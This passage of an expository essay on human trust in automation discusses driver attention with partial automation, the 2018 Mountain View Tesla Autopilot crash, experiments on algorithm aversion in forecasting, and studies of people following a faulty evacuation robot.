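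It is less clear how much the mental model matters in an emergency. Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, studied 26 people and found that drivers' mental models, but not their trust in the system, influenced how they reacted when it failed. In the AAA Foundation's study, owners' test scores did not predict how they handled difficult situations in a simulator at the end of the six months. Neither study was large enough to settle the question. As a group, though, the owners fell between the well-trained and barely trained drivers of an earlier study, both in what they knew and how they drove.

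### How attention changes over a month

Knowing a system's limits helps only a driver who is watching the road. IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab have recorded what drivers do with their hands and eyes as they get used to partial automation. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes the first study, in which 20 volunteers each drove a car for about a month. Ten had a Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control, and ten had a Volvo S90 that also had lane centring, which Volvo calls Pilot Assist.

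After a month with Pilot Assist, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the beginning, according to IIHS scientist Ian Reagan in The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Study Underlines the Perils of Driver Disengagement* (2020). They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. Attention declined less among the Evoque drivers, whose car still required them to steer.

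A later study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, used the Volvo again, with 29 drivers in three groups over four weeks. In two of the groups, drivers using Pilot Assist were more likely to be distracted or to take their hands off the wheel in the last two weeks than in the first two. In the third group, both behaviours were common throughout.

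The third group's car had improved attention reminders, according to CarExpert's *study shows how new car safety tech is driving people to distraction*, yet its drivers were not the most attentive. A few careless drivers could account for this result, because each group had only nine or ten people and the groups differed in both drivers and software. The reminders evidently did not stop distraction, but the study doesn't establish whether they reduced it.

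Drivers also learn what the car allows. In a separate study, people who had never driven a Tesla used a 2020 Model 3 with Autopilot. The Car Guide's *Distracted Drivers Learn to Skirt Limits Set by Partial Automation Systems* reports that many quickly mastered the timing of its attention reminders. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the institute's president, David Harkey, says that if drivers learn from a car that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds, they will do just that.

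This makes behaviour harder to use as a measure of trust. A driver who takes her hands off the wheel in the fourth week may have come to trust the steering more, or she may trust it as much as before but have learned that the car takes a while to warn her. The comparison with manual driving is also hard to interpret, because people can choose to switch the system on where the road is easy, and their attention might wander there anyway. A change from one fortnight to the next in the same car is better evidence that experience changed the driver's behaviour.

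Design can also encourage drivers to stay involved. Some systems switch off when the driver turns the wheel, while others stay on and allow a little steering. IIHS found that drivers accustomed to the first kind were less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in awkward situations. These drivers have learned that steering turns the assistance off, so their reluctance need not mean that they trust their cars more than other drivers do.

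### The Mountain View crash

On the morning of 23 March 2018, a 38-year-old software engineer was driving to work in California in a Tesla Model X he had owned for about four months. Autopilot had been on for the last 19 minutes. In Mountain View, an exit lane leaves the motorway on the left, and a paved triangle called a gore separates it from the through lanes. The gore ends at a concrete barrier behind a crash cushion.

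About six seconds before the crash, Autopilot steered left into the gore. The NTSB could not establish exactly why, but the line on the right of the gore was worn and the line on its left was easier to see. Two seconds later the system no longer detected a vehicle ahead, so the car began to accelerate from 62 mph towards the 75 mph the driver had set. It hit the crash cushion at 71 mph. The car had given no collision warning, and the driver neither braked nor steered. He died in hospital that afternoon.

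The driver had a game open on his phone, and the phone's data traffic was consistent with online play. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Autopilot's steering error and the driver's failure to respond because he was distracted, probably by the game, and relied too much on the system. It also found that the car did not monitor his attention effectively. Another collision 11 days earlier had wrecked the crash cushion, and the NTSB concluded that the driver would most likely have survived if the authorities had repaired it in time.

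The driver already knew that Autopilot could go wrong at this spot. His family and a friend told investigators that it had steered towards the gore many times. Four days before the crash, he texted the friend that it had "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". The car's records contain two similar incidents, apparently near the gore, on 27 February and 19 March. Both times his hands were on the wheel and he steered back within two seconds.

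### Why a known fault did not stop him

His mental model included the fault and even its location, so ignorance is not the explanation. Most participants in the experiments knew less than that about their cars. His trust, at least as he described it to his friend, had the functional specificity that Lee and See recommend. But to remember the fault at the right moment, he had to notice that he was approaching the gore, and someone absorbed in a game may not notice.

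The earlier incidents may also have reassured him. Each showed that Autopilot could make a dangerous mistake, but also that he could correct it in time. The phone's records show the game active on every morning commute that week, including on 19 March, when he last corrected the car. He may have concluded that he could play on the way to work and still correct the car when it drifted. This is a guess, but it fits the records, and if it is right, he overestimated himself as much as the car.

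The fault was also intermittent. Investigators found two incidents in 15 days of records, although they may have missed others. If there were only two, the car passed the gore correctly on about 87% of those mornings. A driver who sees a fault on every trip will take over at that point out of habit, but if it appears only every week or two, the driver's memory of it can fade over the uneventful trips in between, much as Beggiato's drivers forgot limits they didn't encounter.

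But an uneventful trip was poor evidence that the danger had passed. With a one-in-eight chance of a mistake and a concrete barrier ahead, watching the road for the ten seconds or so it takes to pass the gore was easily worth the effort. Moray's objection to calling people complacent is weak here because this driver knew what could fail and where, whereas the officers of the Royal Majesty had never known their receiver to fail silently for hours.

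Autopilot's alerts gave him little help. The system judged attention by detecting slight turns of the steering wheel by the driver. On a motorway, behind another vehicle, it allowed three minutes without detecting any before it showed a warning. On the final trip it detected no hands on the wheel for about a third of the time it was active. It gave two visual alerts and one audible alert early on, and none in the last 15 minutes. A driver could easily take the lack of alerts as a sign that he was doing enough.

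The NTSB concluded that turning force on the wheel is a poor measure of attention. After the crash, Tesla shortened the time before warnings and added an immediate alert when the system detects unusual lane lines and no hands on the wheel. Nobody knows whether these changes would have prevented the crash. Even a better alert would have had to draw the driver's attention away from his game within six seconds.

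Three other crashes that the NTSB investigated between 2016 and 2019 were similar. In Williston and Delray Beach, Florida, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry crossing the road, and the Tesla's driver died. In Culver City, California, another Tesla on Autopilot ran into a parked fire engine. Each time the NTSB found that the driver had relied too much on the system and that its design had let him stop paying attention.

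### Names, marketing and the first impression

Before a driver has used a system, her trust in it depends partly on its name, the advertising and what other owners say. The Mountain View driver watched online videos about Autopilot and belonged to a Facebook group for owners. Tesla's official information was cautious. The manual contained more than 50 warnings about the system's limits, and before switching on the automatic steering, drivers had to accept an on-screen notice that they must keep their hands on the wheel and that the feature did not make the car autonomous.

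The notice also called the steering feature "Beta", the software industry's word for an unfinished version. Tesla said it used the word to encourage vigilance. But people who believe that an aircraft's autopilot flies without help may take the name Autopilot to mean that the car needs no supervision. The car's behaviour could also mislead drivers. According to the notice, the steering feature was for motorways with a central divider and no crossing traffic, but drivers could switch it on wherever the car detected lane markings. A driver who finds that it works on an ordinary road may reasonably assume that its makers meant it for such roads.

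Beggiato and Krems's experiment suggests that flattering descriptions do not raise trust for long, because people lose trust when they discover what the description left out. But their participants met the omitted problems within 56 km. A real driver may go for months without meeting a serious problem, and until she does, the system's name or advertising can keep her trust too high.

Courts and regulators have addressed these questions since the crash. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen Autopilot's attention alerts. In April 2024 it settled the lawsuit brought by the Mountain View driver's family. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in Florida and ordered it to pay about $243 million. The driver in that crash was using Autopilot and had reached for a dropped phone.

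In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ruled that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" misled consumers, and Tesla then stopped using the term in its marketing in the state. The ruling concerns what buyers are likely to understand by the word, not how much the word changed anyone's driving. A new name will do little to change the opinions that owners have already formed from driving the car.

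### Driverless taxis

Five days before the Mountain View crash, an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, whose job was to watch the road, had been streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip. One way to deal with inattentive drivers is to build cars that don't depend on them, such as driverless taxis, in which a passenger can watch television without making the trip more dangerous.

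The taxi passenger also cannot act on her doubts once the ride has begun. A driver with partial automation can trust it a little and keep her hands near the wheel, but the passenger can only decide whether to get in. Her position resembles that of the F-16 pilots, whose trust mattered mainly when they decided whether to leave Auto-GCAS switched on. Her mental model also matters less, because she needs to know whether the service as a whole is safe enough, not which lane markings cause the car to make mistakes.

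A passenger can learn very little about the risk of a crash from her own rides. Even if a service had a terrible record of one crash in every 1,000 rides, a passenger who took 50 rides would have a 95% chance of never being in a crash. Smooth braking and sensible turns may raise her trust with each ride, but they are mainly evidence about comfort. To judge the risk of a crash, she has to rely on statistics from far more rides than she will ever take.

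Comparing passengers with people who have never used such a taxi also shows less than it seems to about how riding affects trust, because people choose whether to ride. Suppose that, before a service opens, 300 people in a town of 1,000 trust driverless cars at 7 out of 10 and the other 700 trust them at 3. If 60% of the first group and 5% of the second try the taxis, and nobody changes their mind, a survey will still find average trust of 6.3 among riders and 3.6 among non-riders.

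Repeated surveys still have this problem. As a service grows, people who are more cautious try it, which can lower riders' average trust even if every one of them trusts it more than before. Passengers who dislike their first ride may not take another, so a survey of regular customers will miss them. Asking the same people before and after their first ride would help, but would still show only how riding affects people who were willing to try it. To learn how it affects more reluctant people, researchers could offer free rides to a random half of a group of non-riders and later compare trust between the two halves, counting everyone whether or not they rode.

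## Forecasting algorithms: trust lost after a visible error

In this research, a forecasting algorithm is usually a statistical formula that predicts an outcome from data about a case. Outcomes such as sales or exam results are hard to predict exactly, so users see the algorithm miss nearly every time, even when it is the best forecaster available. A taxi passenger, by contrast, may take hundreds of rides without seeing a serious mistake.

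In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies and found that statistical formulas outperformed human judges. Grove and colleagues later analysed 136 studies and found an average advantage of about 10%. Yet only 31% of the 183 clinical psychologists Vrieze and Grove surveyed in 2009 used algorithms in their predictions. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gave this reluctance its usual name and tested whether it grows when people see an algorithm make errors.

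### A choice between a model and a person

In the first of five studies, 361 people played a business school's admissions officer. They read details of real past applicants, such as test scores and interview quality, and forecast how each had ranked among classmates on a measure combining grades, classmates' respect and career success. A statistical model made forecasts from the same details.

Before the paid part, most participants went through 15 practice applicants. One group made forecasts and then saw the true results. Another group saw the model's forecasts and the results, and a third group saw their own forecasts and the model's. A control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether to base their bonus on their own forecasts or the model's for ten new applicants. Each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth earned $1.

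Studies 3a and 3b used the task of ranking US states by their number of departing airline passengers. After ten practice rounds, participants chose who would make a single paid forecast. An exact answer earned $1, and each place of error cost 15 cents. Study 4 returned to the admissions task but had people choose between the model and an earlier participant.

The model was the better choice in every study. It would have earned the average participant $1.78 instead of $1.38 in Study 1, and 49 cents instead of 30 in Study 3b. *Reproducing the original findings*, a reanalysis of Study 3b, gives the number of people who chose it:

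| What participants saw in practice | Chose the model | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control group) | 145 of 267 | 54% |
| Their own forecasts | 157 of 261 | 60% |
| The model's forecasts | 111 of 253 | 44% |
| Both | 106 of 255 | 42% |

Overall, 57% of people who had not seen the model's forecasts chose it, compared with 43% of those who had. Seeing their own errors made no significant difference.

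The effect was stronger in the admissions task. Its size, calculated from the published test statistics, was 0.38 in Study 1 and 0.23 in Study 4, both admissions studies, but only 0.12 and 0.15 in the two airline studies. On this scale, 0 means that seeing both forecasters had no effect on the choice and 1 means that it settled the choice completely. In the practice rounds, people's errors were about 15% larger than the model's in these two admissions studies and at least 90% larger in the airline task. So people may take some account of how much better the model is, although the studies also differed in other ways.

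Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both forecasters saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen its forecasts, though in Study 3a the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

Self-confidence affected participants' choices here, as it had in the milk plant. They chose the model more often when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts than when it was their own. In Study 2, where everyone saw both forecasters, some participants could earn the bonus by coming within 20 percentiles of the correct answer instead of 5. They became more confident in their own forecasts but not in the model's, and fewer of them chose the model.

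### Expecting a near-perfect machine

One explanation is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect, so any error shocks them. Dzindolet and colleagues proposed this after experiments in which people searched photographs for a camouflaged soldier with the help of an automated aid. In their 2003 paper, participants trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even a reliable one, unless they had an explanation of why it might err. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites later work by Renier and colleagues, who found that people lose trust in algorithms quickly after an error, regardless of its severity.

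Such expectations can be far too high. In Study 3b, the control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only 6 correctly. People who had watched the model during practice still expected 15.

But participants overestimated themselves too. The control group expected to get 17 states exactly right, when the true figure was about 2. After practising, people lowered this estimate to 8, so experience roughly halved their expectations of both the model and themselves. If disappointment were the whole explanation, they should have turned against their own forecasts as well. In Study 3a, people who had watched the model said it had done about as well as they expected, though they may have misremembered their expectations.

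In Study 3b, people who had watched only the model reported less general confidence in it than the control group did, averaging 3.34 rather than 3.75 on a five-point scale. People who had watched only themselves averaged 2.78 for confidence in their own forecasts, compared with 2.92 in the control group, a difference too small to be reliable.

Even after watching the model, participants were on average more confident in it than in themselves, yet most chose themselves. Across the studies, most people who were equally confident in both also chose the human. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) distinguishes aversion based on beliefs about an algorithm's ability from a plain dislike of choosing one. The 2015 results suggest that participants had both. If people need the model to be clearly better before they give up their own judgement, a modest loss of trust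 is enough to change their choice.

Seeing the errors improved calibration on one measure but worsened it on another. People who saw both forecasters had a more accurate idea than the control group of how rarely the model would be exactly right. But they expected it to miss by 6.5 places on average, while the control group's guess of 5.1 was closer to the true figure of 4.3.

### Mistakes that are easy to spot

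Some errors reduce trust more than others. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) had people search for targets with an automated aid. When the aid made errors on easy trials, participants trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult trials, where they most needed help.

A person who fails at easy tasks will usually fail at harder ones too. An accountant who can't add, for example, is unlikely to understand tax law. But the tasks that machines fail at are often different from those that people find difficult. Suppose an aid makes 5 errors in 100 easy cases and 20 in 100 hard ones, while its user would make 1 and 40. She would make the fewest errors, 21 in all, by deciding the easy cases herself and following the aid on the hard ones. If the aid's errors on easy cases lead her to ignore it altogether, she will make 41.

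Unless somebody tells her the right answers, she can recognise most of the aid's 5 mistakes on easy cases but few of its 20 mistakes on hard ones. She also doesn't notice when the aid was right and she would have been wrong. Her impression of the aid therefore comes largely from the easy cases, where she needs it least.

In *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman ran four experiments on how people respond to blatant mistakes, which they define as ones that even people with little expertise can confidently recognise. Participants avoided a forecasting model more after blatant mistakes than after equally large mistakes that were harder to spot, and the same was true of a language model in a reasoning task. They also avoided a person who had made a blatant mistake, much as they avoided an algorithm.

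This last result weakens the claim that people forgive humans for errors they would not forgive in machines. Some of the apparent intolerance of machines may be leniency towards oneself, because the human whose errors had so little effect in the 2015 experiments was usually the participant. In Study 4, where the human was a stranger, seeing his forecasts significantly lowered confidence in him, though by less than seeing the model's forecasts lowered confidence in the model.

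### Letting people adjust the forecast

People who reject a model because they know it will sometimes be wrong may accept it if they can step in when they think it has made a mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to forecast 20 school students' percentiles on a mathematics test. Participants had access to a statistical model and learned that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

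One group of participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all. A second group could change each forecast by up to 10 percentiles if they chose the model, and a third could overrule it for 10 of the 20 students. A fourth group saw the model's forecasts and could use them as they liked.

People were considerably more likely to choose the model when they could adjust it, which made their forecasts more accurate. In a second study, how much they could adjust it made little difference, so people apparently wanted some control but did not much mind how much. In a third study, people who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process, thought better of the model, and were more likely to choose an algorithm again.

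Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with a new task, forecasting hourly bicycle rentals. Of the participants who could not change the model's forecasts, 51% chose to use it, compared with 74% of those who could adjust the forecasts by up to 50 bikes. Graphs of how the model used the weather and the time of day made little difference, as 64% of participants chose the model with the graphs and 60% without. The study had 280 participants, too few to detect a small benefit from the graphs.

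The bicycle results also show why letting people adjust a model improves accuracy even if their adjustments make its forecasts worse. The model was off by about 80 bikes on average. The group that could not adjust it was off by 128, which implies that the 45 people who rejected it were off by about 179. If people who rejected the adjustable model did equally badly, those who accepted and adjusted it were off by about 85. Their adjustments would then have added only about 5 bikes of error per forecast, while accepting the model would have spared each of them nearly 100.

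In both experiments, participants were told the model's average error but did not see it make mistakes. The results show that people are more willing to use a model they know is imperfect when they can adjust its forecasts, but not that adjustment restores trust after a visible error. The benefit of allowing adjustments may not be specific to machines. In a supplementary study, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people also preferred to use another participant's forecasts when they could modify them.

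### When people prefer an algorithm's advice

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They asked people to make an estimate, gave them advice and let them revise it. The measure was the weight they put on the advice:

Weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight a person gives to advice ranges from 0, if she ignores it, to 1, if she adopts it completely. In one experiment, participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, and the advice was always 163 pounds. Half of them thought the advice came from an algorithm, and half thought it came from other people. The first group gave the advice an average weight of 0.45, and the second gave it 0.30. At those averages, someone whose first guess was 183 pounds would move to 174 if she thought the advice came from an algorithm,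 and to 177 if she thought it came from other people.

Participants showed the same preference when they forecast the popularity of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the results of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

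People who prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's can still trust the algorithm too little. In another experiment, participants knew that the algorithm combined 314 people's estimates, while the human advice came from one person. They should have adopted the algorithm's estimate outright (a weight of 1) and moved about halfway towards the person's (a weight of about 0.5). They gave the algorithm's estimate more weight than the person's, 0.34 compared with 0.24, but it fell further short of the weight it should have had.

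Professionals made even less use of algorithmic advice. Seventy national security specialists, many of whom made forecasts for their jobs, gave little weight to advice from either an algorithm or a person. When an algorithm's advice was available, their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants.

### Does seeing errors explain the difference?

Logg and colleagues argue that the two sets of results are compatible because their participants had not seen the algorithm make errors. In Hoff and Bashir's terms, Logg and colleagues measured initial learned trust, while the 2015 experiments showed how trust changes with experience. The 2015 control groups support this explanation, since they either preferred the model or were about evenly divided. Those experiments randomly assigned people to see the model's forecasts or not, so seeing the forecasts must have caused the drop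 in trust.

But it can't explain all of the difference. Logg and colleagues repeated the control condition of the airline task and found that 66% chose the model over themselves, compared with 54% in Study 3b. Neither group had seen any errors, yet this 12-point gap is almost as large as the 14-point effect of seeing the model's forecasts. When the alternative was another participant, 88% chose the model. Having seen an algorithm fail can therefore matter less than whether people are comparing it with themselves or with someone else.

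Some experiments have not found a loss of trust after errors. Logg and colleagues cite work by Dijkstra in which people still preferred a computer's advice on logic problems after seeing it err. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller followed 87 people through a series of forecasts that included bad advice from an otherwise good adviser. Their results did not confirm algorithm aversion, but with so few people, the study could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in Study 3b.

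Recent meta-analyses find no general aversion to algorithms. According to *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), people prefer AI to humans when they think it is more capable and see no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they prefer humans, by a moderate margin of half a standard deviation on average. The preference for AI was stronger in experiments where each participant judged either an AI or a human, but not both. A meta-analysis by Li found a small but decreasing reluctance to accept AI. These meta-analyses estimate general preferences, so they don't show how much trust people lose after an error.

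In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), about 45% of participants rejected an algorithm's correct advice, both among the general public and among cadets at the US Military Academy. Both groups did this more often than they accepted incorrect advice. This may not be algorithm aversion, however, because people also discount advice from other humans. Only a comparison with identical human advice could show how much of the resistance was due to the algorithm.

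### When avoiding the algorithm is reasonable

A person could have good reasons to avoid an algorithm, although the 2015 paper's subtitle says that people do so "erroneously". Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes research by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti suggesting that people will risk very bad forecasts for a better chance of very good ones. Suppose a model is always off by 10 points, while a person is off by 2 half the time and by 30 the other half. The model is more accurate on average, but the person is the better choice if only forecasts within 5 points are useful. This reasoning doesn't justify avoiding the model in Study 1. Participants there earned a bonus only for forecasts within 5 points, but the model would still have earned them more.

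Another possible reason is that people, unlike a fixed formula, learn from mistakes. Participants in the 2015 studies rated humans well above the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. In seven experiments, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that consumers avoid algorithmic advice partly because they assume algorithms cannot learn. This assumption is often false, and telling people that an algorithm can learn reduced their aversion.

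When the formula is fixed, the argument has some force. Suppose a new forecaster's errors start 4 points larger than a model's and shrink by a tenth of a point with each case until they are 2 points smaller than the model's. She will match the model after about 40 cases, but her later gains won't make up for her early losses until about case 90. Rejecting the model could still be worthwhile in the long run for someone starting a career.

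Choosing human forecasts in the hope that they would improve was a poor decision in these experiments. In the airline studies, the choice applied to only one forecast, so there was no time to improve. In the admissions task, participants received no feedback during the ten paid forecasts, and practice had taught them little. The 206 people in Study 2 were off by an average of 29.1 percentiles during practice and 28.6 afterwards, while the model was off by 22.6 both times.

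Even a forecaster who expects to become more accurate than the model can use it in the meantime. She can write down her own forecast for each case, act on the model's, and compare both with the result. She would learn just as much from her mistakes without suffering their consequences, and her records would show when she had become the better forecaster.

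## Robots as guides in an emergency: following a robot that has already failed

In 2016 researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) reported an experiment in which participants watched a robot lose its way in an office building, then followed it minutes later when the smoke alarm went off. The robot's earlier errors made no visible difference to whether they followed it. By contrast, people who saw a forecasting model make errors were less willing to use it afterwards, even when it forecast better than they did.

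The robot was a prototype for guiding people out of burning buildings. Wagner explains in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021) that exit signs cannot adapt when a route becomes blocked or overcrowded, but a robot might. People also tend to leave by the door they came in through, even when another exit is nearer. A robot that directs them elsewhere can save lives if they follow it, but it can lead them into danger if it is wrong.

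### The experiment in the building

Robinette, Li and colleagues ran the main experiment with 26 people and reported it in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. Each participant followed a brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room to fill in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. It went directly to the room for half the participants, but for the other half it first entered the wrong room and circled twice.

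Once the participant was in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participant opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red lights and pointing its white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. The participant could also leave through the entrance, which had exit signs. All 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it fail earlier.

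That count leaves out two people who stayed in the conference room, according to Ubergizmo (2016). Including them, 26 of 28 followed.

The researchers then tested worse failures with 16 more people. For several of them, the robot stopped on the way to the room, and an experimenter said it had broken down. For six, the robot pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture during the emergency. In R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), Robinette says that of all 42 participants, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. So 11 of the 16 people in these later tests followed it. Even among the six directed to the dark room, most did not go back to the entrance.

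Participants said afterwards that they had trusted the robot. In the slides for his talk *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, Wagner reports that they had concentrated on the robot and that few had noticed the exit sign.

### Was following it a mistake?

The title of the 2016 paper calls this overtrust, but the main experiment alone does not prove it. The back exit was real, and the smoke was in the hallway that led to the entrance. Suppose a participant starts out 90% sure that the robot can find the exits, and that a robot that can find them takes a strange detour one time in ten, while one that can't does so half the time. After seeing a detour, she should be 64% sure that the robot can find the exits. She should still follow it if she thinks the smoky hallway has a less than 64% chance of being safe.

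She trusts the robot much less, but she behaves the same as someone who saw no detour. An operator in the milk plant could likewise lose trust without behaving differently.

A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (2016) objected that leading someone to a meeting and leading an evacuation are different functions, so a robot's failure at one is little evidence of how it would do at the other. But both depend on finding the way around the same building, so the detour was at least some evidence that the robot would be a poor guide in an evacuation. The decision to follow the robot towards the dark room is harder to defend, because people could see that it was not an obvious way out, although only six people faced that choice.

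### Virtual buildings, where failures mattered

The same group had expected a different result, because people in its online experiments had stopped following a robot that had failed. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, asked people to find their way out of two virtual mazes and to choose before each one whether to use a robot guide. In the emergency version, they had 60 seconds to get out and "survive". The guide either went straight to the exit, took a long way round, or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight.

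Of the 30 people whose robot did well in the first maze, 29 used it again, compared with about half of the 60 whose robot failed. Reported trust fell by a similar amount, and the kind of failure people had seen made no reliable difference.

People's use of the robot matched their stated trust less closely when the reward was money. They could earn a $1 bonus that shrank after 30 seconds. After the robot failed, 42 of 60 people still used it, although 20 of those 42 did not say they trusted it. Twelve of the 20 gave curiosity as their reason. Using a robot is therefore weak evidence of trust when little depends on the choice.

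In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) used a virtual office that resembled the later physical experiment more closely. A robot led participants to a meeting room, either directly or by a roundabout route. An alarm then sounded, and they had 30 seconds to get out. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while a clearly visible sign pointed to another exit about as far away.

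| | Virtual maze, emergency version | Virtual office | Real building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of pressure | 60-second countdown | 30-second countdown | Smoke and an alarm |
| Alternative to the robot | Searching alone | A marked exit nearby | The marked entrance |
| Experimenters in the building | No | No | Yes |
| Followed after good guidance | 29 of 30 | 71% | 13 of 13 |
| Followed after poor guidance | About half | 24% | 13 of 13 |

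Chance cannot explain the gap between the last two columns, because a result of 13 out of 13 is compatible with a true rate of about 80% but not with one near 24%.

### What differed between the settings

Time pressure alone cannot explain the difference, since the online participants could see a countdown. The idea of danger cannot explain it either. In the mazes, 85% of people chose the robot at first when a bonus was at stake, but only 70% did when "survival" was. Many of those who declined wrote that they did not want to put their lives in the hands of a machine. An imagined emergency made people more selective, whereas nearly everyone followed the robot when there was smoke in a real corridor.

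A more likely explanation is the alternatives people had to following the robot. The maze instructions told participants that about half of people got out without a robot, so they knew their odds of getting out alone. In the virtual office, 85% of those who did not follow the robot took the marked exit nearby. In the real building, few people noticed the exit sign, and those who didn't see another way out could not easily act on their doubts about the robot.

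A later virtual experiment, which Wagner describes in his review, supports this explanation. A robot offered to lead people to an exit on the right, and some of them also saw a crowd running to the left. Without the crowd, 75% followed a robot that had made no mistakes and 60% followed one that had. With the crowd, 45% followed the robot that had made no mistakes and less than 12% followed the one that had. An earlier mistake therefore reduced the share who followed the robot by 15 percentage points when it was the only guide and by at least 33 when people could follow a crowd instead.

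Physical presence may still matter in itself, because real smoke is alarming in a way that a picture of smoke isn't. This has been hard to test. Someone who panics in a convincing false emergency could get hurt, and an unconvincing one produces doubtful data. The group tried virtual reality as a compromise in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022). According to the paper, the earlier work left many factors unexplored.

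### Trust in the robot or in the people running it

The participants in the real building knew that they were in a university experiment, and the experimenters had asked them to follow the robot. They could reasonably assume that Georgia Tech would not lead them into a fire. They also gave the emergency low scores for realism. Anyone who did not believe in the fire risked little by following the robot, and trust, as Lee and See define it, requires the possibility of harm.

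One maze participant said that the programmers, not the robot, deserved the trust. But deference to experimenters does not explain all the results. People who take their cues from experimenters should become more wary of a robot when an experimenter says it has broken down, yet most people in the exploratory groups followed it anyway. The online participants also knew they were in an experiment, yet most of those in the virtual office abandoned a robot that had led them astray.

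Better evidence comes from people who don't know they are being studied. Wagner's slides summarise an experiment by Booth and colleagues (2017) in which a robot asked students to let it through a secure door. The students were unaware of the experiment and had recently received security warnings. When the robot had an excuse, 80% let it in. Of the 15 students who said they had considered that it might be carrying a bomb, 13 opened the door anyway. They could not have been relying on an experimenter to keep them safe, although they may have assumed that the robot's owner was harmless.

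The 2016 experiment therefore shows that people relied heavily on the robot, but it is only modest evidence that they overtrusted the robot itself. A useful comparison would be to replace the robot with a lit arrow on a stand, pointing to the back exit. If just as many people followed the arrow, that would suggest people follow conspicuous directions in smoke regardless of the source.

A larger physical study also found a high rate of following. In *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), researchers set off a smoke alarm during an experiment with 112 unsuspecting people, and 95% followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit. The study compared different guide designs, and it compared people alone with people in groups. It confirms that people comply with robots in such emergencies, but it does not show that they still do so after a robot has made errors.

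### How the situation can override experience

In Hoff and Bashir's terms, the two groups of 13 differed in learned trust, since one had seen the robot fail, but the emergency put them in the same situation, and they then behaved identically. The emergency may have raised trust, for instance if the alarm made a robot labelled as an emergency guide seem suited to the task. It may also have left trust unchanged but stopped people from considering how much they trusted the robot, or made every alternative look worse, as in the calculation above. Participants later said they trusted the robot, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because people who have just followed a robot have a reason to say they trusted it.

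The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure. This fits how people behave in emergencies without robots. According to *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023), most people stay calm and comply closely with directions. This usually helps them, because the person giving directions in a fire tends to know more than they do.

Wagner recommends that evacuation robots look and act authoritative, with beacon lights and forceful gestures, so that people who would otherwise ignore an alarm leave the building. But an authoritative manner makes wrong directions as persuasive as right ones. His first principle is that the robot must do no harm, so the more readily people obey it, the more accurate its directions must be.

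### Apologies and promises

In the virtual office, the robot did lose most of its followers after a bad first trip. Robinette and colleagues tested whether a message could persuade people to follow the robot again. Each participant saw at most one message, in a speech bubble above the robot.

| Message | When it appeared | Did more people follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Apology for taking so long | On reaching the meeting room | No reliable increase |
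| Promise to be a better guide "next time" | On reaching the meeting room | No reliable increase |
| Apology for taking so long | During the emergency | Yes |
| Promise to be a better guide "this time" | During the emergency | Yes |
| "This exit is closer" | During the emergency | Yes |
| Empty bubble | During the emergency | No reliable increase |

After the late messages, about as many people followed the robot as followed one that had made no mistake. Robinette and colleagues suggest that a promise about "next time" is weak because there may never be a next time, whereas a promise about "this time" concerns a decision the person is making now. The direct comparison of early and late messages supports this for the promise, but for the apology the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

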